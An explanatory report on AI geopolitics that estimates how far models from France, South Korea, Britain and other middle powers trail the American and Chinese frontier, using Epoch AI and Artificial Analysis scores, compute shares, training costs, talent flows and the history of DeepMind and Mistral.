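Analysts most often attribute the narrowing to the growing size and cost of training runs. Laboratories that had good researchers but no company or government willing to pay for huge numbers of chips could no longer build leading models.

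Model development also moved from universities to companies. Companies produced 93 of the 102 notable models of 2025 by themselves, and universities produced two. This hurt countries whose main strength was academic research. European universities could keep publishing excellent papers while their countries dropped out of the count. The University of Oxford, with 17 notable models since 2014, is the only European organisation among the 20 most prolific in Stanford's list, which counts DeepMind as part of Google.

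Foreign ownership made this worse for Britain. BCG notes that larger American companies have bought several significant British AI start-ups. Winter-Levy and Leicht add that America's deeper capital markets have drawn promising young companies across the Atlantic. A country can fall in the rankings this way even if most of its researchers stay.

Winter-Levy and Leicht also describe a feedback loop that helps the leaders stay ahead. More computing power lets a company train better models, which attract more users, and the company spends the revenue from those users on more computing power. Winter-Levy and Leicht think a milder version of this loop helps explain why Europe gained so little from the internet.

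The argument explains well why late entrants struggle, but it is incomplete, because Chinese developers caught up while American export controls restricted their supply of chips. They had advantages that most late entrants lack, including a very large home market, many engineers and wealthy technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

China's progress also changed how people saw the field. Until early 2025, one could still argue that the United States was alone at the frontier. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which by Stanford's account briefly matched the best American model the following month. BCG stresses that other Chinese companies kept advancing at a similar pace afterwards, partly by building on one another's open-weight models. China, like the United States, now had several developers near the frontier.

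Some people could draw the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. If a company with restricted access to chips could get so close to the leaders, a well-funded one in Paris or Seoul might do the same, especially since it can download the same open-weight models. Winter-Levy and Leicht accept that efficient imitation might let middle powers trail the frontier by a year or so, and that the value of this depends on whether small differences in performance prove decisive.

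The choice of measure also explains part of the change. BCG still ranks Britain third in the world for notable models and influential papers, counting from the 1950s. In a count of models released in 2025, Britain has one, the same as Canada, France, Singapore and Hong Kong.

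## How far behind are the best models built outside the US and China?

In the summer of 2026, the best Chinese models were about five months behind the American frontier. South Korea's best was perhaps nine months behind, and France's was well over a year behind. These estimates are rough because they depend on how one defines a lag. Most other countries have no recent model on the main index.

### How Epoch AI's index works

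A single benchmark stops being useful once the leading models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks, old and new, on one scale. The calculation gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and predicts a model's score with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

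On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 on the index should score 50 per cent, a model at 150 should score 88 per cent, and a model at 130 should score 12 per cent.

Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' difficulties and the models' capabilities together, using all the results, and lists a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was new, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

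It is safest to compare models' scores within one table, because every new result enters the same calculation and can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, had 134.9 points in Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025 and 135.3 in the one from September 2026. A later page, Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3*, gives it 133.

### Turning a score into months

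A country's lag is how long its models take to reach a level of capability after any model first reaches it. To measure China's lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on each day and finds the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months in data up to December 2025. It was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and four months at its shortest.

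By the same table, France was about eight months behind the United States. Mistral's Medium 3, released on 7 May 2025, scored 134.9. The first American model to reach that score was OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.4 and was released 237 days earlier, on 12 September 2024.

That figure is very uncertain, because Epoch AI's confidence interval for Medium 3 ran from 124.9 to 136.5. At the top of that range, Medium 3 matches o1-mini, and the first clearly better American model is o1, from December 2024, which makes the lag just under five months. At the bottom, Medium 3 is level with the original GPT-4, and the first American model more than a point ahead is Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, which makes the lag 14 months. Without the one-point allowance, GPT-4 itself would count as better, and the lag there would be 26 months.

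By September 2026 Epoch AI had a tighter interval for Medium 3's score, from 132.0 to 136.5, which narrows the estimated lag to between five and eight months. This estimate is still simplified because it varies only Medium 3's score and holds the other models' scores fixed.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date, because the frontier moves in jumps. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored between o1-mini and o1. It came four months after o1-mini, the last leading American model it had matched, but only one month after o1, the first American model to score higher. Epoch AI's four-month minimum for China fits the first way of counting. The table applies both methods to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, with the one-point allowance.

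| Model | Score | Months since an American model passed its level | Months since the last American leader it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China, January 2025) | 139.7 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium 3 (France, May 2025) | 135.3 | 8 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (France, April 2026) | 142.5 | 13 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 (China, July 2026) | 157.3 | 4 | 5 |

France fell further behind by either count. Medium 3.5 was about as capable as o1, which was then 16 months old. China kept pace. Every Chinese model that set a national record in 2026 did so four to six months after an American model had passed its level.

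These lags are also measured on the day of release, when they are smallest. A country's lag then grows until it releases a better model. By 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 was still China's best model in the table, and its lag had grown from four months to six. Medium 3.5's lag had grown from 13 months to 17. Epoch AI's average for China includes the time between releases, so it is a stricter measure than the table.

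### Why points and months can disagree

A quicker method is to divide a gap in points by the speed of the frontier. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. On that basis, a gap of 8 points is worth about seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were also 8 points behind the best closed ones on average, but only four months behind.

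Most of the difference comes from a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index for each one. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat an earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the leader's, the gap grew to six months.

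A gap in points also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months, because progress is uneven. The top score rose from 153.1 in mid-November 2025 to 161.7 in late April 2026, a rate of about 20 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes less than five months. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more than eight months after GPT-5, and those two models are also about 8 points apart.

For a country far behind, the estimated lag can differ by several months depending on the method. At its release, Mistral's Medium 3.5 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader at the time. Dividing that gap by the trend gives a lag of 16 months, while using release dates gives 13.

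Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the open-weight comparison is also a more recent check on China's lag. The open-weight lag of four to six months is a little shorter than China's average of seven months for 2023 to 2025.

### Scores from other countries

Epoch AI's September table has no South Korean, Canadian, Indian or Japanese models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that covers South Korea. The two scales are unrelated, so scores can be compared only within a column.

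| Country and date | Best-scoring model | Epoch AI index | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2026 | – | 173 | – |
| United States, summer 2026 | Claude models | 162.5 | 63 |
| China, summer 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 57 |
| South Korea, summer 2026 | Motif 3 | not listed | 47 |
| France, summer 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 42 or lower |
| United Arab Emirates, summer 2026 | Falcon-180B (2023) | 111.7 | 42 or lower |
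| Canada, India and Japan, summer 2026 | – | not listed | 42 or lower |

The South Korean scores come from Money Today (2026), a Seoul business newspaper, which reported that Motif 3, at 47, and Upstage's Solar Pro 4, at 42, were the two highest-scoring models from outside the United States and China. So no model from the other countries in the table can have scored above 42. The newspaper identified the American model with 63 points as Claude Opus 4.6. That is probably a mistake, since Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave the later Opus 4.8 only 56 in July. The Artificial Analysis article is also the source of Kimi K3's 57.

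Artificial Analysis called South Korea a "clear third", Edaily reported. That is a fair ranking, but Money Today explained that it reflects the number of competitive South Korean models, not a model that rivals the leaders. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31. In the same month, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with only 27 billion parameters, had scored 52.

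By a rough estimate, South Korea's Motif 3 is about nine months behind American models. By August both indices had scored at least nine of the same American and Chinese models. A straight line through those nine pairs of scores puts Motif 3's 47 at about 151 on Epoch AI's scale, a level American models passed in November 2025. The real lag could easily be a year, because some of the nine models are three points off the line and all of them scored above 50, so Motif 3 is outside the range the line was based on.

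The blanks in the table for Canada, India and Japan are weak evidence about how good their models are. Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be near the frontier, and it leaves out even good models if they have scores on fewer than four benchmarks. Still, a model that rivalled the leaders would probably have been tested enough to be included. The Emirati entry, Falcon-180B, dates from September 2023, when Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released it. It was already 14 points behind GPT-4 at the time.

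Britain's lag depends on whether Google DeepMind's models count as British. Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025 listed them as both American and British. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, had the top score, so counting it as British would have reduced Britain's lag to zero. By May 2026 Epoch AI was listing DeepMind's models as American only. Without them, the best British model in the September table is Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, from July 2023.

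The American lead probably widened in the autumn. Mistral Medium 3 was 27 points below the top score in September and 40 points below it in the later figures, which put the best model at 173. That is almost a year's progress at the earlier rate. Countries whose best models did not change between September and November therefore fell much further behind in capability in only two months.

The French figures above understate what Mistral can now do, because Epoch AI's September table does not include the newer Mistral Large 4. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Large 4 a score of 26 on the latest version of the other index, compared with 5 for Medium 3.5, so Large 4 is evidently a big improvement.

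Large 4's score of 26 does not mean that it is weaker than Motif 3, however, because Artificial Analysis regularly replaces its tests with harder ones. LG's first K-EXAONE model, for example, scored 32 in January, when The Korea Times (2026) reported that it ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs K-EXAONE* gives it 22 on the August version of the tests, and Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* estimates its score at 14 on yet another version.

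### The RAND Europe estimate

The best-known published estimate of Europe's lag is shorter than France's current lag. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), puts European companies 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese models. The estimate relies on Artificial Analysis's scores for one European model, Mistral's Magistral Medium. It scored 75.3 per cent on a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects, compared with 85.1 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1.

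Epoch AI's scores support this estimate of 6 to 12 months for 2025. Mistral's Medium 3, released that spring, was 8 to 11 months behind. But Medium 3.5 came almost a year later, and in that time the leading American score rose about twice as much as Mistral's. The 6 to 12 month figure is therefore best quoted as a 2025 estimate.

### The size of national models

Government-backed models have mostly been small. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of those trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

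Parameter counts are a better guide to a project's budget than to its results. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. A project of that size is clearly not an attempt to match the leaders. But larger models aren't always better. Motif 3, with 314 billion parameters, comfortably outscored K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion, and the Chinese model with 27 billion outscored both.

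### Do public benchmarks flatter the followers?

Training a model with particular tests in mind can raise its scores more than its general ability. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and considers such training a plausible reason. If so, its four-month estimate of the gap is too low. The same bias may affect Motif 3 and Medium 3.5, which are both open-weight, so the South Korean and French lags could also be underestimates.

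Medium 3.5 did no better in an independent evaluation. Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) ranked it 32nd of the 46 models on the Vals AI index and 10th of the 18 open-weight models. Artificial Analysis has added tests to its index that are harder to prepare for. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the newest version includes 657 private tasks in which a model has to operate business software.

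Artificial Analysis uses mostly English questions in its main index and tests other languages separately, so a Korean or French model may be more useful at home than its score suggests. Edaily reported doubts in South Korea about judging models by this one index, especially now that companies want systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. These limitations could affect the order of models with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain gaps of more than a year.

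### Distillation

A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs gets a higher score than it could have earned alone, so the score partly reflects the stronger model's ability. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released one of Meta's Llama models that it had trained further on answers from its own R1.

This makes China's short lag harder to interpret. If Chinese developers depend heavily on outputs from American models, the five-month lag partly measures how fast they can copy, and it could lengthen if American companies stopped them. Benchmark scores show that Chinese developers have stayed behind the frontier since 2023, but that is equally consistent with dependence on distillation and with a shortage of chips, so the scores can't be used to determine how much distillation goes on. Chinese developers may also be distilling from Chinese models. Alibaba had released a much stronger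 model, Qwen 3.8 Max, about two weeks before Willison wrote about the small one.

Distillation explains less about the position of France or South Korea. Developers there can also train on the outputs of Chinese and American open-weight models, but they still trail China by at least several months, so distillation alone has not been enough to close the gap.

### Unreleased models

All these scores are for models that people outside the company can test. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable systems, for safety or commercial reasons. Developers elsewhere may also hold models back, but a company trying to prove that it can compete has less reason to do so. The gap between what American companies and others have built is therefore probably wider than the gap between their public models.

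How much unreleased models matter depends on the use. A hospital can choose only among models on sale, but a government worried about cyber attacks also has to consider unreleased ones.

### Does a lag of a year matter?

For many uses, the lag does not matter, because a model that is good enough for a task stays good enough when somebody builds a better one. CNAS gives the example of Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch and well below the frontier. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and found it did this better than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The canton gave up some general capability to keep control of its documents.

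The gap matters more for long and difficult work. At the start of September 2026, Medium 3.5 was 20 points behind the American frontier. When the index launched, five points corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. If that relationship still holds, the leading model could handle tasks about 16 times as long as Medium 3.5 could. Even half that difference would determine which model a company could leave to work unsupervised.

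Negele and colleagues argue that short lags already have large commercial effects. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion in June 2025, while Mistral's revenue for that year was forecast at about $60 million. They take this as a sign that the best product wins most of the customers. The comparison is suggestive at best. OpenAI also had a famous product, far more money and several years' head start, so a small difference in quality cannot explain all of the more than hundredfold difference in revenue.

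They also argue that as developers use AI to do more of their own research, the company with the best model may improve it faster than its rivals can improve theirs. A constant lag in months would then mean a growing gap in capability. Something like this may have begun in the autumn of 2026, when the top score rose much faster than its earlier trend, but a few months is too little data to tell whether the use of AI in research was the cause.

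## Who has the computing power and money to train at the frontier?

American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and China has perhaps a tenth of it. Several other countries could pay for one frontier training run, but it is much harder to also pay for the experiments before it, serve millions of users afterwards, and then do it all again with a bigger model.

### Where the chips are

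By the most commonly quoted estimate, the United States and China together have 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. CNAS opens its index of sovereign AI projects with this figure, which comes from Epoch AI. Epoch estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (groups of AI chips wired together to work on one job) and China had 15 per cent. Negele and colleagues at RAND Europe used the same data to put the European Union's share at nearly 5 per cent.

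Epoch AI gets these shares by listing clusters, estimating each one's speed from the number and type of its chips, and adding up the results by country. By March 2025 the list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset. Governments usually announce their supercomputers and companies often don't, so the list probably overstates Europe's share.

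The Chinese entries are the hardest to check. To protect its sources, Epoch AI publishes them without names or links and rounds them to one significant figure. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese totals as lower bounds.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate based on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so trade data show where most of them go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses this method to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves 18 per cent for all other countries, compared with 10 per cent in the older data. But the American share was rising again and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成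 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. If the highest estimate were right, China would have had about 2.9 million, or a sixth of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, generally without breaking American rules, and Epoch AI's estimate excludes those chips.

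China's own chip industry can't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres, including those under construction, were in China in July 2026.

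In the cluster data, the United States had five times as much computing power as China, while China had only about three times as much as the EU. That smaller gap doesn't explain why China has several developers close to the frontier and the EU has none. Who owns the chips and what they use them for must explain some of the difference.

### Who owns and uses them

A country can host computing power that its own companies don't control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covers 47 countries and territories and separates the activities of each one's companies from the activities on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland, for example, have nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution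 that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of an activity is enough to give a government control.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The United States hosts only slightly more than that, and its total includes chips owned by SpaceX and many others. Some of the computing power in other countries must therefore belong to the five companies. The estimates of ownership and hosting cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate how much.

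Most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic, for example, relies heavily on Amazon. By January 2026 the two companies had built two data centres with an estimated 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*.

A developer in Paris or Seoul can rent chips, so a country with a small share of the world's computing power can still train one good model. But a company that rents depends on its supplier and the supplier's government, and it has to compete with much bigger customers for capacity.

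Few developers outside the United States and China have trained very large models so far. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch AI's data, adds up the estimated training compute of notable models by the developer's country. By August 2026, the two countries accounted for nearly all of it. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often infers it from the hardware they used and how long they used it, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains.

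Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly reported major concentration of AI chips in operation.

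A country has to buy much more computing power each year just to keep its share of the world's AI capacity. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If a country keeps buying the same amount, its share of new capacity falls to 40 per cent of its original level after one year and to 16 per cent after two. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe's share of total capacity has already fallen to about 5 per cent, from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025.

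### Electricity

Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres worldwide could draw about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly as much as New York State uses at its peak. European industry paid more than two and a half times as much for electricity as American industry in 2023, which seems like a severe disadvantage.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think the price of electricity matters less than how quickly a site gets power. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its value. Doubling the electricity price would cost it less. Chips and other computing equipment account for most of the expense, and they cost about the same everywhere.

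One ranking of places to build data centres puts the United States and the United Arab Emirates at the top, mainly because big projects move fastest there, and Germany last. But a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Electricity is therefore the input where other countries have the best chance of overtaking the United States. They would gain the data centres, though, and American companies might well own those.

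European planning rules are a serious handicap to training AI at the frontier. New data centres in the EU wait about four years on average for approval. At the current rate, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter would grow almost fortyfold in that time.

### What companies and governments spend

The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion in 2026 on building computing clusters, roughly 2 per cent of American GDP, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in June. Plans had grown by October, when Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* gave these figures for capital spending in 2026:

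- Amazon, about $220 billion
- Alphabet, up to $205 billion
- Microsoft, about $170 billion
- Meta, up to $145 billion

These four total as much as $740 billion. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon's figure also covers warehouses. Only a small part of the AI computing this money buys will train frontier models, and most will serve customers. But those customers' payments help fund the next generation of models, and few companies elsewhere can count on such income.

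Private investment is also heavily concentrated in the United States. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to the AI Index. Its figures for 2024 were $109.1 billion for the United States, $9.3 billion for China and $4.5 billion for Britain. The Chinese figure understates what China spends, because it leaves out most state funding and what companies such as Alibaba invest from their own profits. EU start-ups received about 6 per cent of global investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024.

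Europe's share is low partly because it has less long-term capital to invest. Pension assets in the EU were worth about 32 per cent of GDP in 2022, compared with 100 per cent in Britain and 142 per cent in the United States, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

Governments have tried to fill the gap, but few have committed much money. CNAS finds that the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 per cent. Outside the top tier, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, whereas Amazon plans capital spending of about $600 million a day.

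Even these totals overstate what governments have spent. CNAS combines announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money paid out, because it often can't tell from its sources which is which. A government may announce the full cost of a ten-year project at the start, including private money that nobody has yet committed.

A project's budget may also cover much more than computing power. CNAS lists a government AI cloud in Abu Dhabi with a budget of $3.54 billion and just over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the chips were the only expense, they would cost almost $900,000 each. Epoch AI's figures for a planned American site with 300,000 Blackwell chips imply a cost of about $43,000 per chip, so most of the Abu Dhabi budget is probably for other things.

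Money doesn't guarantee a supply of chips. CNAS (2026) reports that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build, because new factories take years to complete. A government that decides to spend heavily has to outbid customers who ordered earlier and in larger quantities, and it may also need an American export licence.

### What a training run costs

South Korea's A.X K1, which the company SK Telecom trained from scratch with government backing and released in December 2025, is a good example of what a national project can do. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

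6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

According to CNAS, pretraining took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. As a rough check, this means each chip would have performed 2 to 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is plausible.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 250 times as many as A.X K1. Epoch AI calls this estimate speculative, but even if it were three times too high, Grok 4 would still have taken more than 80 times as many. At the pace of SK Telecom's cluster, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 50 years.

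The next table converts the operations into H100-hours, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100, and then into dollars, at an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour. It includes DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI estimates at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Training operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (South Korea, December 2025) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | $3 million |
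| DeepSeek-R1 (China, January 2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million | $6 million |
| Grok 4 (United States, July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $700 million |

If costs have kept growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, a leading training run in mid-2026 would have cost about $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion. This estimate is rough because the starting figure is itself uncertain. Negele and colleagues assumed growth of 2.4 times a year and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

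Any large economy could afford a sum like that. Europe also has enough chips in total. A 5 per cent share of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 would equal about 850,000 H100s, and 150,000 of them could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in just over three months. But Europe's chips are spread across many sites and many owners, who bought them for other work.

The final run is also a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $2 billion going to serving users and $5 billion to research and training. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments rather than the final runs of released models. Spending has risen greatly since then. OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone is worth $300 billion over five years from 2027, an average of $60 billion a year. If OpenAI pays it in full, one year's payment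 would cover at least 25 training runs at the 2026 price.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence that a country might not need this much money. It took about twice as much computing as A.X K1 and less than a hundredth as much as Grok 4, yet in February 2025 it briefly matched the best American model on a public ranking. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3, the model it built R1 from, cost about $5.6 million, which dozens of governments could afford.

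The argument that followers can catch up cheaply doesn't depend on DeepSeek being unusually brilliant. Leaders pay for many failed experiments to find the methods that work. Followers can read the papers, download open-weight models and repeat only the successes, on chips that get better every year. DeepSeek published its methods and weights, so the next follower could start from there. Most middle powers would also find it easier to buy American chips than DeepSeek did.

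Small models offer some support for this argument. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI. Its developers put much of their effort into choosing and cleaning the training data. However, one of those benchmarks is a school mathematics competition on which leading models already score above 90 per cent, so it can't measure how much better they are at harder work.

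The comparison with Grok 4 also exaggerates R1's efficiency. Grok 4 came out almost six months later and was considerably stronger. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, five times as many as R1. R1 got a better result two years later with a fifth of the computing, which is impressive but much closer to the normal pace of improvement in training methods.

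Critics of the argument also point out that the $5.6 million excluded salaries, the purchase of the chips and, as DeepSeek itself said, its earlier research and experiments. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had been building large clusters of Nvidia chips for years, and DeepSeek trained its models on American chips that it had bought legally because export restrictions came late, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. A newcomer would have to pay for the research, staff and chips before it could train a model that cheaply.

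Experience may be even harder to acquire than chips. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 a year after DeepSeek's R1, with better chips and half as much computing, and could learn from R1's published methods. Its successor, A.X K2, still scored far below China's Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. This suggests that spending about as much on training as DeepSeek did is not enough by itself, though one company's results don't prove that others would fail, and another South Korean model, Motif 3, did much better.

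Developers must also pay to serve users. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from another Washington think tank, argues that DeepSeek's success left China with "stubborn compute bottlenecks" in running models for large numbers of people. Developers can avoid part of this problem by releasing open-weight models, since customers then supply their own chips, but they give up much of the revenue. Even with an enormous home market, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, Epoch AI estimates.

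A newcomer's most serious difficulty is keeping up with the frontier after reaching it. R1 came only a month after an American model had passed its level of capability, but the record-setting Chinese models of 2026 were four to six months behind when they were released. Chinese models have also grown, and Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1. Chinese developers stay close to the frontier using about a tenth of the world's computing power, rather than a few thousand chips.

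DeepSeek's example therefore suggests that the capability test is easier to pass than the scale test. A middle power with a very good team and perhaps tens of thousands of chips could plausibly produce a model within a year of the frontier. To repeat that each year, it would need a budget that grows as fast as the leaders' costs, even if it always spends much less.

### Where the best researchers work

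China educates more of the world's top AI researchers than any other country, but most of the very best work in the United States. MacroPolo, an American think tank that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, found that about 47 per cent of top-tier researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Among a smaller elite, more than half worked at institutions in the United States, 12 per cent in China, 8 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in continental Europe.

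These figures are four years old, and conference papers are an imperfect guide to talent now that companies publish less of their best work. If the figures are still roughly right, Britain and continental Europe together have more of these elite researchers than China. The two-country view is weakest on talent, although Europe's researchers are spread over many small centres and some work for American companies.

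Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States each year has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent fall in the last year alone. That gives other countries a better chance of keeping the people they train, but it will help them build frontier models only if those people can also get enough chips. The five American companies that own most of the world's chips can also offer researchers jobs without asking them to emigrate.

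## Do Britain and France have frontier developers of their own?

Britain hosts one of the world's leading AI laboratories, Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. France has Mistral AI, an independent company founded by French researchers, but in the summer of 2026 its models were more than a year behind the frontier. Britain has therefore spent public money trying to get AI companies that it can keep, and France has spent public money trying to help Mistral catch up.

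### DeepMind from start-up to subsidiary

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a memo published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis recalled that many people then thought of general AI as science fiction. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, which The Next Web describes as Google's biggest European acquisition until then. British merger law then applied mainly to companies with domestic sales of more than £70 million, and DeepMind had hardly any sales.

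The sale gave DeepMind money that it would have struggled to raise in Britain. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that Alphabet, Google's parent, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts, more than twice the purchase price. DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, on revenue of £826 million, almost all of it from other Alphabet companies. An independent DeepMind would have needed new customers and a new source of chips.

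DeepMind's managers still spent years asking for more independence. They wanted a separate legal structure because their research was sensitive, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

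The failed talks are good evidence that Google controlled DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders were famous scientists whom any rival would have hired, so they had about as much bargaining power as employees can have, but Google could still refuse them.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California. Hassabis ran the combined unit. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became chief scientist and reported directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their first big project was a series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text, which Google released as Gemini that December.

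At first the merger increased London's influence. In early 2024 Gemini produced embarrassing historical images, and Google had to suspend part of the service. Hassabis then demanded and got more control, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the head of the unit that built it worked in London.

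### The move to California

That arrangement lasted less than a year. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai. Dean left to start a company with several colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind vice-president.

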